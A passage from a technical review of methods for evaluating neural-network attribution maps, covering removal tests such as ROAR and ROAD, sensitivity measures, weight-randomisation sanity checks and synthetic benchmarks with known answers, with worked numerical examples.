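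Choosing the two tokens was difficult. Four language models proposed where the answer first went wrong, and human annotators checked the proposals. Substituting the alternative token had to correct the answer, and the model had to score the wrong token clearly higher than the alternative. Only 17% to 21% of the failures in instruction following, agent tasks and coding met these conditions, compared with 41% in mathematics. The findings therefore apply to mistakes that depend on a single token, and most of the failures collected were not of this kind.

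Among the usable cases, a heatmap over the input was enough to suggest an explanation for most failures outside mathematics. The most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant word. In one example, a small Qwen3 model used a comma although the prompt forbade commas. The word "commas" in the prompt should have counted against the comma, and its relevance showed this clearly in a larger Qwen3 model but not in the small one. Two of the researchers checked these explanations, but they already knew the correct answer, which makes it easier to find a plausible cause.

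Tracing relevance through a model's layers left many mathematical mistakes unexplained. One model had to predict the next digit after 1.0175²⁰ ≈ 1.4 and chose 0 instead of 1. Knowing which input tokens mattered does little to explain how the model calculated the power.

Tan and colleagues also found that total relevance became more negative in larger models, which they interpret as evidence of genuine improvement. Part of this change is arithmetic, because the scores roughly add up to the logit difference, which becomes negative when a larger model gives the correct token a higher logit than the wrong one, whatever the reason for the improvement. The change in relevance on the instructions themselves, from non-negative to clearly negative, is more informative. The most direct evidence for the heatmaps is that masking about two of the highest-scoring input tokens was enough, on average, to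 stop the model from predicting the wrong token.

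## Testing faithfulness by removing inputs

Tan and colleagues ran a small removal test when they masked the highest-scoring tokens to see whether a model changed its answer. Deleting input features that a network relies on should change its output more than deleting features it doesn't use. A full removal test deletes features in order of their attribution scores and records the target score after each step. Activation patching applies the same idea to internal components.

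### The procedure and its settings

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out a widely copied version for photographs:

1. Compute the attribution map for the class that the network predicts, and rank regions of 9 × 9 pixels by their scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked region with random pixel values and run the network again.
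3. Continue down the ranking for 100 regions, which cover 15.7% of the image.
4. Average the drop in the target score over all steps and all images.

If x(k) is the image after k replacements and L is the number of steps, the result for one image is

(1/(L + 1)) · Σk [f(x(0)) − f(x(k))], with k running from 0 to L.

A larger value means a faster drop and therefore a better ranking. On 5,040 images from each of three datasets, LRP did best, followed by deconvolution and then the plain gradient. On one dataset of scenes, the gradient did worse than a random order. All five authors had helped to develop LRP. The test also suits LRP better than the gradient because, as Samek and colleagues acknowledge, replacing a region with random values is a large change, whereas a gradient describes the effect of tiny ones.

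Anyone who runs such a test has to choose the order of removal, the step size, the replacement value and the score to record. The order can start with the most relevant features or the least relevant ones. Suppose an image has four patches and the target score changes as follows:

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
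| Least relevant first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If the points are joined with straight lines and the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, the area is 0.30 for the top row and 0.675 for the bottom row. A good map has a small area in the top row and a large one in the bottom row, so the difference of 0.375 is a convenient summary. The formula from Samek and colleagues uses only the top row and gives (0 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.8)/5 = 0.56.

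Petsiuk, Das and Saenko popularised the names "deletion" and "insertion" in 2018. The top row is a deletion curve. An insertion curve starts from an image with its features removed, often a blurred copy, and restores the most relevant features first. If both tests use the same replacement, the insertion curve is the bottom row read from right to left, so its area is also 0.675.

The step size matters when features are redundant. On the small network from the first section, removing the inputs one at a time from (1, 1) gives outputs of 1, 1 and 0 in either order, so the test cannot rank the two inputs. The number of steps can also change which method does better. For a handwritten 0, Ancona and colleagues found that removing the pixels chosen by occlusion lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, removing those chosen by Integrated Gradients had the larger effect.

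No replacement value is neutral. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring over image segments and reports that filling each segment with its own average colour hid less information than using one colour for all of them, especially when the segments were small. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* instead uses inpainting, which estimates the missing pixels from their surroundings. In that test, Integrated Gradients caused by far the fastest initial drop, then levelled off. The review links this pattern to adversarial examples, a problem that did not affect occlusion or LRP. A fast initial drop can therefore mean that a method has found pixels that easily fool the network, which are not necessarily the pixels that usually support the class.

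Finally, the recorded score may be a logit, a probability or the accuracy over many images. Accuracy changes only when a prediction switches between right and wrong, so a fall in confidence from 0.99 to 0.6 doesn't affect it.

### Sensitivity-n and related measures

A removal test uses only the ranking of the features. Cubing every attribution score would leave the curves unchanged, although it would ruin a decomposition. Ancona and colleagues proposed a property that also involves the sizes of the scores. A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set S of n features,

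Σ Ri over the features in S = f(x) − f(x with S removed).

When n is the total number of features, this is completeness. On the small network at (1, 1), with removal meaning replacement by 0, two methods pass at different values of n:

| Method | Scores | n = 1: sum and actual drop | n = 2: sum and actual drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0, 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

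No pair of scores passes the tests in both columns, because n = 1 requires both scores to be 0 and n = 2 requires them to sum to 1. The same conflict arises in larger networks. Sensitivity-1 requires each score to equal the drop in output from removing that feature alone. Sensitivity-2 then requires the drop from removing any pair to equal the sum of the two separate drops, which fails if the features interact.

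Ancona and colleagues conclude that the methods they compare (gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion) all pass the sensitivity-n test for every n only if the model behaves linearly. Their proof assumes that every nonlinear model contains a pair of interacting inputs, but x1² + x2² is nonlinear and has no interactions. With a zero baseline, both occlusion and Integrated Gradients pass on this function for every n. Gradient × input fails because it gives both inputs twice the correct score.

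Since real networks fail the exact condition, Ancona and colleagues measured how closely each method meets it. For each n, up to about 80% of the features, they drew 100 random sets of n features and computed the correlation between the sum of the scores and the actual drop in the output. They averaged the results over about 1,000 inputs per dataset.

Occlusion did best for very small sets, but its correlation fell steadily as the set size n grew. In networks without gates, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did better on large sets. On Inception v3, the gradient-based methods often got the sign of the effect wrong. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, every method reached near-maximum correlation at nearly every n, which suggests that this network added up the effects of individual words. The best method therefore depends on whether the user cares about single features or large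 groups.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura introduced faithfulness correlation in 2020. It is nearly the same calculation at one chosen set size. It takes random sets of inputs of that size and correlates the sum of each set's scores with the drop in the output when those inputs are replaced by their baseline values. The measure ignores overall scale, so doubling every score doesn't change it. Nishankar and colleagues reported a null result for this measure in their August 2026 benchmark.

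Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues in 2019, does depend on the scale. It subtracts a random perturbation I from the input and compares the actual drop with the drop that the scores predict:

infidelity = average of (Σ Ii·Ri − [f(x) − f(x − I)])².

Lower infidelity is better. Each score Ri is multiplied by the change in its feature, so here it is an effect per unit of change. On the small network at (1, 1), let I be (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) with equal probability. The output then drops by 0, 0 and 1 respectively. The gradient gives both features a score of zero, which has an infidelity of 0.33, while the Integrated Gradients scores have an infidelity of 0.17. The lowest possible value, 0.11, comes from scores of one third each, which satisfy neither Sensitivity-1 nor completeness. If the perturbations are tiny instead, the gradient has an infidelity of zero. The choice of perturbation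 therefore determines whether the measure favors a sensitivity or something closer to a decomposition.

### The objection that removal creates unfamiliar images

All these measures run the network on altered inputs. A photograph with grey holes or patches of random colour is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the image is strange rather than because evidence is missing. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls this one of the "most fatal flaws" of the test. The paper includes random noise alongside real attribution maps in its comparison, and attributes the fall in output both to the information in the removed pixels and to the isolated holes they leave.

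In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks with the same architecture reached 63.53% when trained on images altered in the same way. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed for classification, which the original network could not use.

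### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). For each attribution method, they computed maps for all the training and test images and replaced the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour. They then trained five new networks from scratch on each altered dataset and measured test accuracy, taking lower accuracy as a sign of a better map. With 18 methods and three collections of photographs, this required 540 altered training and test sets.

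The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels at every level of removal. SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the input, also did worse than random, and the averaging worsened the results for both the gradient and Integrated Gradients. But Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad did far better than random. Squaring a single map without averaging did only slightly better than random.

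These striking results come from retrained networks, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge are not the networks that produced the maps. Their demonstration on artificial data shows why this difference matters. The data have 16 features that share a common source of noise, and only four of them carry information about the label. They fitted a linear model and removed the 12 uninformative features first, which they regard as the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until they started removing the informative features. They conclude that only ROAR reveals that the ranking is bad.

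However, a least-squares model generally gives the uninformative features nonzero weights because they help it cancel the shared noise, so removing them damages the model. ROAR correctly indicates that these features carry no information about the label by themselves, but an attribution map that highlighted them could still describe the model faithfully. ROAR tests which pixels a new network needs to learn the task, and these can differ from the pixels the original network uses.

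Redundancy is a related problem. If either of two parts of a bird is enough to identify its species, removing one may not lower the retrained network's accuracy, even if the original network relied on it. Hooker and colleagues therefore test several levels of removal and look for a sudden drop in accuracy.

### Smoothed maps under ROAR

Hooker and colleagues noticed that squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the less successful methods removed scattered pixels. Later work suggests that this difference in shape partly explains why the two methods did better. In a ROAR test on small photographs, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found Grad-CAM slightly ahead of its own more detailed method, InputIBA. Spatially smoothing the InputIBA maps closed the gap.

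Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested the effect of the removed region's shape alone. They removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area from photographs of birds, then retrained. Neither choice uses any information about the network.

| Share of the image removed | Accuracy after removing random pixels | Accuracy after removing a random rectangle |
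|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A random rectangle scores much better than scattered pixels as an "explanation" under ROAR, because a missing pixel is easy to guess from its neighbours, while a missing block may remove a bird's whole head.

Song and colleagues also blurred real attribution maps before running ROAR. This lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the score, in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. Only Grad-CAM gave inconclusive results, because its maps are already coarse. Without added blur, the maps' roughness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods.

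They argue that blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, and a better ROAR score therefore does not prove that the map is more informative. The information-theoretic argument is correct, but blurring could still make a map more useful by suppressing noise in the ranking, as SmoothGrad aims to do. The blurring experiment alone would not rule out either explanation. The random rectangle result is harder to explain as noise suppression, because the rectangle has no signal to recover. They recommend reporting the roughness of the maps alongside the ROAR scores, which takes almost no extra effort.

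### When the shape of the mask reveals the class

Retraining also lets the new network learn from which pixels were removed. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which the network must tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution method marks the object, and the test paints it grey. A retrained network can still infer the answer from the position of the grey patch, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives a good attribution map a bad score.

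They express the problem with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much A reveals about B. Let C be the class, M the mask of removed pixels and v the altered image. Then

I(v; C) = I(v; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | v).

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The test should measure only the first term on the right, which is what someone who already knows the mask can learn about the class from the image. In the left-or-right task, this first term is zero, the mask carries one bit about the class, and the last term is zero because the grey patch already shows the mask, so the whole result comes from the mask.

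Rong and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

They make the missing pixels hard to detect by setting each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours and adding a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, they solve the equations for all of them together.

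With this change, the two removal orders ranked the methods much more similarly. With a fixed fill colour and retraining, the smoothed version of Integrated Gradients ranked last of the method's four variants when the most relevant pixels were removed first, but best when the least relevant pixels were removed first. With the new fill, it ranked best in both cases. Across eight methods, the correlation between the two rankings rose from −0.01 to 0.61.

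The new fill also made retraining largely unnecessary. Rankings of attribution methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were, up from 0.15 and 0.09. Rong and colleagues call the version without retraining Remove and Debias (ROAD). It took 33 seconds to evaluate one method, compared with about 65 minutes for ROAR.

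ROAD has the practical advantage of testing the original network. But agreement between the two removal orders does not make the ranking correct, because both could share a bias. Song and colleagues found at least one shared bias. Blurring the maps improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more often than it improved the ROAR score. Averaging neighbouring pixels fills a single missing pixel well but turns a large hole into a vague patch of colour, so compact masks still destroy more information than scattered ones.

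### Separating the replacement from the ranking

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, accept that people will keep using different replacements, from average colours to images generated by diffusion models. They look for a score that ranks the methods the same way whichever replacement is used. To get one, they combine the two removal orders in a single measure, like the gap in the four-patch example.

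In the example, suppose an unnatural replacement lowers the output by an extra 0.1 whenever the image is partly altered. The three middle values in each row then fall by 0.1, and the areas shrink from 0.30 to 0.225 and from 0.675 to 0.60. Either area alone would give a different impression of the map, but the gap between them is still 0.375, which is why comparing them can help.

Blücher and colleagues report consistent rankings across 40 replacement strategies, which removes an important way to get a favourable result by choosing the settings. However, subtracting the results of the two removal orders works only to the extent that the strangeness of the altered images affects both equally. It may not, because removing the most relevant pixels may cut out one compact object, while removing the least relevant ones erases the background around it.

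### Fine-tuning once on random holes

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) returns to the idea of training the network on damaged images, but places the holes at random instead of using attribution maps to position them. It fine-tunes the classifier once and tests every attribution method on the same fine-tuned network. Because the holes are random, the network cannot learn to associate their shape with a class.

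The test removes only a random subset of the highest-scoring features, and never removes more than fine-tuning did. For example, if the limit is 10% of a 1,000-pixel image, a test that would otherwise remove half of the top 400 pixels removes 100 instead of 200. A companion test removes random features from the rest of the image.

Zheng and colleagues checked the test on maps whose order of quality they already knew. They took a map from an established method and replaced growing shares of it with noise, from none to all. A good test should rank the versions from least to most noisy. The table gives the rank correlation with the known order when the most relevant pixels are removed first. The ideal is −1, and a positive value means the test tended to rate the noisier maps higher. R-Fidelity is an earlier test that also removes random parts but does not fine-tune the network.

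| Original map and dataset | Ordinary removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared SmoothGrad, CIFAR-100 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Squared SmoothGrad, Tiny ImageNet | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps in almost exactly the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to leakage through the mask and possible difficulties in retraining. F-Fidelity did much better, but at −0.60 it still misplaced some versions. R-Fidelity was already perfect in three of the four rows, so most of the improvement there came from removing fewer pixels at random, and fine-tuning made a difference only in the hardest case. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, all four tests ranked the image maps correctly.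 On short film reviews, even ordinary removal recovered the order in both directions, so the problem seems less serious for some text classifiers.

The check shows only that F-Fidelity can distinguish a map from a degraded copy of itself, which is easier than comparing Integrated Gradients with LRP. It also assumes that the original map is better than noise, which Hooker and colleagues' results would call into question for several popular methods. The fine-tuned network still differs slightly from the one the user wants to explain, though less than a network trained from scratch does.

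### A current comparison on vision transformers

Recent papers still often use the simple version of the test. In *What Helps—and What Hurts*, Su and Luo (2026) compare four methods on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, including their own, BiCAM, which combines attention weights with class gradients in the later layers and keeps the negative scores that Grad-CAM discards. They set the image's 196 patches to zero one at a time, in both orders and without retraining, and report the gap between the two areas.

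| Method | ImageNet | VOC, two classes | COCO, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Rollout | 0.269 | 0.148 | 0.181 |
| LRP-based method | 0.340 | 0.403 | 0.398 |
| AGCAM (attention with class gradients) | 0.369 | 0.427 | 0.414 |
| BiCAM | 0.382 | 0.463 | 0.441 |

BiCAM leads on all three datasets, and the differences are statistically significant. On ImageNet its lead over AGCAM is only 0.013, and it comes entirely from removing the least relevant patches first. AGCAM does better when the most relevant patches are removed first, with a smaller area of 0.161 against BiCAM's 0.165. Attention Rollout gives the same map for every class. It does comparatively well on ImageNet, where most pictures contain only one class, but falls far behind on the other two datasets.

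BiCAM's temperature, which controls how evenly it spreads the attention weights, matters almost as much as the choice between the best two methods. Su and Luo set it to 2, which gives the score of 0.463 on VOC. A temperature of 3 would have raised the score to 0.490 but reduced the overlap between the highlighted area and the object from 0.37 to 0.21. A researcher who tuned BiCAM on the removal test alone would therefore have chosen 3, even though 2 locates the object better.

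## Testing with randomised networks and planted evidence

Unlike removal tests, which change the input, another kind of test changes the network and checks whether the attribution map for the same input changes too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) motivates this test with the example of an edge detector, which uses no network but draws outlines that look strikingly like some attribution maps. Someone who judges maps by eye could mistake such outlines for evidence of how a network works.

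### Randomising the weights

The test has four steps:

1. Compute the map for one class with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random values and compute the map for the same image and class again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, in 17 stages, and on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later found a bug in the code that had kept these two methods' maps identical when the early layers changed. The result for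 fully random networks is therefore doubtful, but when Sixt and colleagues ran their own version of the test, Guided Backpropagation was still insensitive to a random last layer.

For gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the outcome depended on the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues used four:

- the rank correlation of the signed scores;
- the rank correlation of their absolute values;
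- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch;
- the correlation between histograms of edge directions (HOG).

The signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The other three stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages.

The difference arises because gradient × input multiplies each gradient by its pixel value. Suppose an image has four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1. The trained network's gradients are 3, −1, 2 and −2, and the randomised network's are −2, 4, 1 and 1. Gradient × input gives (0, 0, 2, −2) for the trained network and (0, 0, 1, 1) for the randomised one. The signed rank correlation is 0, but the rank correlation of the absolute values is 1, because both maps are zero at the two black pixels and equally large at the two white ones.

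Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation were both among the methods whose maps changed least on Inception v3 when measured by SSIM, so Grad-CAM's pass depends on the other evidence.

A second version of the test randomises the labels instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, although its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input still showed the digit's shape, though many of the signs had changed.

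### Why the later layers can stop mattering

Sixt and colleagues found that many versions of LRP fail the test too, and they give a mathematical reason. Passing relevance back through one layer amounts to multiplying it by a matrix. Under the z-plus rule, each column of that matrix lists the shares that one unit passes to the units below, so every entry is zero or more and each column sums to 1. With two units in each layer, the matrix might be

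Z = [[0.6, 0.3], [0.4, 0.7]].

Suppose that an explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first unit, and an explanation of "dog" starts with all of it on the second. If every layer has this matrix, the relevance develops as follows:

| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| 2 | (0.48, 0.52) | (0.39, 0.61) |
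| 5 | (0.430, 0.570) | (0.428, 0.572) |

Each layer averages the columns of the product so far, which shrinks the difference between the two classes to 30% of its previous size. In the limit the columns point in the same direction, so the product has rank 1. The pattern of relevance at the input is then the same for any relevance assigned at the output, apart from its overall size or sign. Sixt and colleagues prove that the product converges to rank 1 for sequences of non-negative matrices that approach a limit, provided that the limit has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns.

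Negative entries can prevent the convergence. For example, the 0-rule might produce the matrix [[2, −1], [−1, 2]], whose columns also sum to 1. After two layers, "cat" gives (5, −4) and "dog" gives (−4, 5), so the explanations remain distinct. The scores also grow, and z-plus avoids this roughness.

Sixt and colleagues measured convergence in trained networks by sending pairs of random relevance vectors back from the final layer and computing the cosine similarity of the resulting vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The main tests used VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

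| Rule or method | Does the relevance converge to one direction? |
|---|---|
| 0-rule | No; in ReLU networks it equals gradient × input |
| z-plus (α = 1, β = 0) | Yes, among the fastest |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | Yes, because its rules are non-negative |
| α-β with α = 2, β = 1 | Yes, to a similarity of at least 0.99 |
| α-β with α = 5, β = 4 | Less strongly on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 |
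| 0-rule in the dense layers, α-β in the convolutional ones | Yes, once the relevance reaches the convolutional layers |
| DeepLIFT | No |

The ε-rule with a tiny ε should behave like the 0-rule, and the γ-rule with a large γ should behave like the z-plus rule. DeepLIFT avoids convergence because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

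The mixed scheme in the table resembles the combinations that practitioners often use. On VGG-16, the last layers affect its map only by brightening or dimming whole areas of an otherwise fixed pattern. On ResNet-50, whose only dense layer is the last one, the scheme does not solve the problem.

The same study compared the map for an image's true class with the map for a random class. SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

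*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these maps more favourably, as representations of the input information that the network uses rather than scores of the inputs. The maps may then be useful for showing what a network detects, but this interpretation gives up the claim that they divide the target score among the inputs.

### Does the test reward noise?

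Several of LRP's developers replied in Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They ran a removal test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing patches with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, although they do worse on the randomisation test. Removal tests have biases of their own, so we cannot tell from this conflict which test is at fault. The paper's analysis of the similarity measure is more convincing.

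For two patches A and B, SSIM includes the factor

(2σAB + C) / (σA² + σB² + C),

where σAB is the covariance of their scores, σA² and σB² are the variances, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is negligible, the factor equals the covariance. A map that keeps half its pattern after randomisation scores 0.5. A program that ignores the network and draws fresh noise each time scores about 0, which is the best possible result. The calibration by Adebayo and colleagues agrees, with an SSIM of about 0.0002 between two maps of Gaussian noise. The measure therefore gives noisy gradient maps an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

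Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when the top of a network is randomised, because part of the network's behaviour stays the same. For example, if the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the output cannot depend on it, whatever the upper weights are. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of units has activations ten times as large as those of another group of the same size. When the strong group's total contribution under new random weights is positive, the weak group's total is larger only about 3% of the time.

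Skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged, preserve even more. Randomising one late layer of a ResNet-34 barely changed the LRP map. This was arguably correct, because the logits remained strongly correlated with their original values.

These arguments answer only part of the case against z-plus. They do not explain why its maps for two classes are similar, because that comparison involves no random weights and noise cannot push SSIM towards 1. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* partly defends z-plus by arguing that similar maps are to be expected, since an image classifier detects much the same features whatever the class and separates the classes only in its last layer. But the last layer weights those features differently for each class, and someone who asks about "cat" rather than "dog" wants to see the effect of those weights.

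The training task also affects the results of these tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained networks to classify only one of two objects in an image, such as a digit and a shape. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed on these tasks, producing maps that highlighted the relevant object and differed visibly from those of a random network. In an ordinary photograph with one large object, a good explanation can look like a drawing of the outlines. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, add that the conclusions for images do not carry over directly to text.

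### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two fixes for the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Smooth MPRT averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and randomises the network from the bottom layer up. Under this test, the gradient methods did worse, while Guided Backpropagation and z-plus hardly changed. However, the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise removed by averaging accounts for only a small part of the gap.

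Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps. It sorts each map's scores into bins, computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, and reports the relative increase after randomising the whole network:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before.

For example, if 70% of the pixels fall into one of four bins and 10% into each of the other three, the entropy is 0.94. If randomisation spreads the pixels evenly across the bins, the entropy rises to 1.39 and the result is 0.47. The reasoning is that a random network is less certain of its answer, so a faithful map should become less orderly.

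This version ranked Guided Backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original finding. But a histogram doesn't record where the scores are, so a map that moved from a bird's head to its tail with the same set of values would score zero, meaning no change. In some settings, LRP's ε-rule, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad also ranked slightly below random scores, and it is hard to believe that all three are worse than random.

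Hedström and colleagues checked the reliability of the three tests by disturbing the images and networks, slightly or severely, and recording whether the results responded appropriately. The original test was not the best in any of 16 settings, but many margins were small. All reliability scores were between 0.52 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect.

Recent papers still use the original design, and the choice of measure still affects the outcome. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomised ResNet-50, VGG-16 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. For VGG-16 and ViT-B/16, the rank correlation between the original and randomised maps was low for LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole image segments, but the HOG correlation was about 0.86. The segments come from the image, so randomising the network does not move their borders.

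*qZACH-ViT* (2026) found a similar conflict on a vision transformer for medical images. After full randomisation, the model's built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which suggests almost no change. But the rank correlation was negative, and the top 10% of patches in the two maps overlapped hardly more than expected by chance. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps without negative scores. The maps (1, 0.9, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.9, 1) rank three patches in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is 0.98.

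*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen at random and reports one minus the absolute correlation between the maps from before and after, so a map whose signs all reverse counts as unchanged. This is sensible for z-plus, where randomising the last layer may only flip the map's sign. For Integrated Gradients, however, a reversal is a meaningful change because the sign separates evidence for a class from evidence against it.

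### What a pass or a failure supports

Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation test only as a yes-or-no check, not to rank methods. Even then, the result depends on how much of the network is randomised. The maps from every method that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree under randomisation, so all the methods passed. Randomising only the last layers is a stricter check of whether a map can distinguish between classes.

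Failing the randomisation test is informative when the network's output has changed. If randomising the weights changes the logits substantially but leaves the attribution map the same, the map cannot explain why the network preferred one class. It may still show which low-level patterns matter, which Sixt and colleagues consider sufficient for some tasks, such as locating signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. If the logits barely change, an unchanged map is not evidence of a flaw in the method. Anyone who runs the test should therefore report both the change in the logits and the change in the map.

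Passing a randomisation check shows only that the map depends on the weights. Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient, and a small modification can be enough to make a method pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) does this for gradient × input and LRP by using the gradients of all the logits and letting the classes compete for each pixel. This change may well improve the maps, but passing the checks is not enough to show that it does.

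### Artificial scenes with a known answer

Testing whether a map is correct, and not just responsive to changes in the network, requires knowing where the evidence is. Nobody knows this in advance for real photographs, because a classifier may use the background. CLEVR-XAI avoids this problem by using computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions about a scene, such as the colour of one object, and a good map should highlight the objects the question is about. The benchmark has 10,000 images, with 39,761 questions about single objects and 100,000 questions that are more complex.

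Two scores compare each map with the target objects. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that falls on the targets. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie on the targets, where K is the number of pixels the targets cover. Neither requires the map to fill the whole object. The test also leaves the network and the images unaltered, unlike randomisation and removal.

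The z-plus rule's success in locating these targets is compatible with the finding by Sixt and colleagues that its maps do not depend on the later layers. In this task, the question influences the hidden layers as the network processes the scene, so the activations may already single out the right object. A backward pass that follows strong activations could then find the object without any information from the last layer. Success on CLEVR-XAI is therefore weak evidence that z-plus can separate two classes in an ordinary image classifier.

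*FunnyBirds* (2023) uses 50 invented bird species, with 50,000 training images and 500 test images. Every complete bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and a program can redraw it without any one of them. Researchers can then compare a part's attribution with the drop in the network's output when that part is removed. This tests the attribution map against the network's measured behaviour rather than an assumption about what the network should use. Redrawing the bird also avoids leaving a grey hole where the part was. The bird is still incomplete, however, so this may only reduce the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

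*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds. Many of the shapes are very small, which makes the test hard for coarse class activation maps.

These designs assume that the network learned the intended solution, but *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that an imperfectly trained network may not have done so. Suppose that two features always agree in the training data. One network may use the first, another the second, and a third their average, all with the same accuracy. A benchmark that expects equal scores for both features would wrongly penalise a faithful map of either of the first two networks. XAI-Units therefore uses hand-built networks whose behaviour is known, like the two-input network in this report's first section. Such a network can prove that a method has a fault, but it gives little indication of how often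 the fault occurs in a large trained model.

### Networks trained to rely on a planted cue

A compromise is to train an ordinary network on data with a deliberate shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, placed every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network correctly classified 97% of backgrounds that contained no animal, so it had learned the shortcut.

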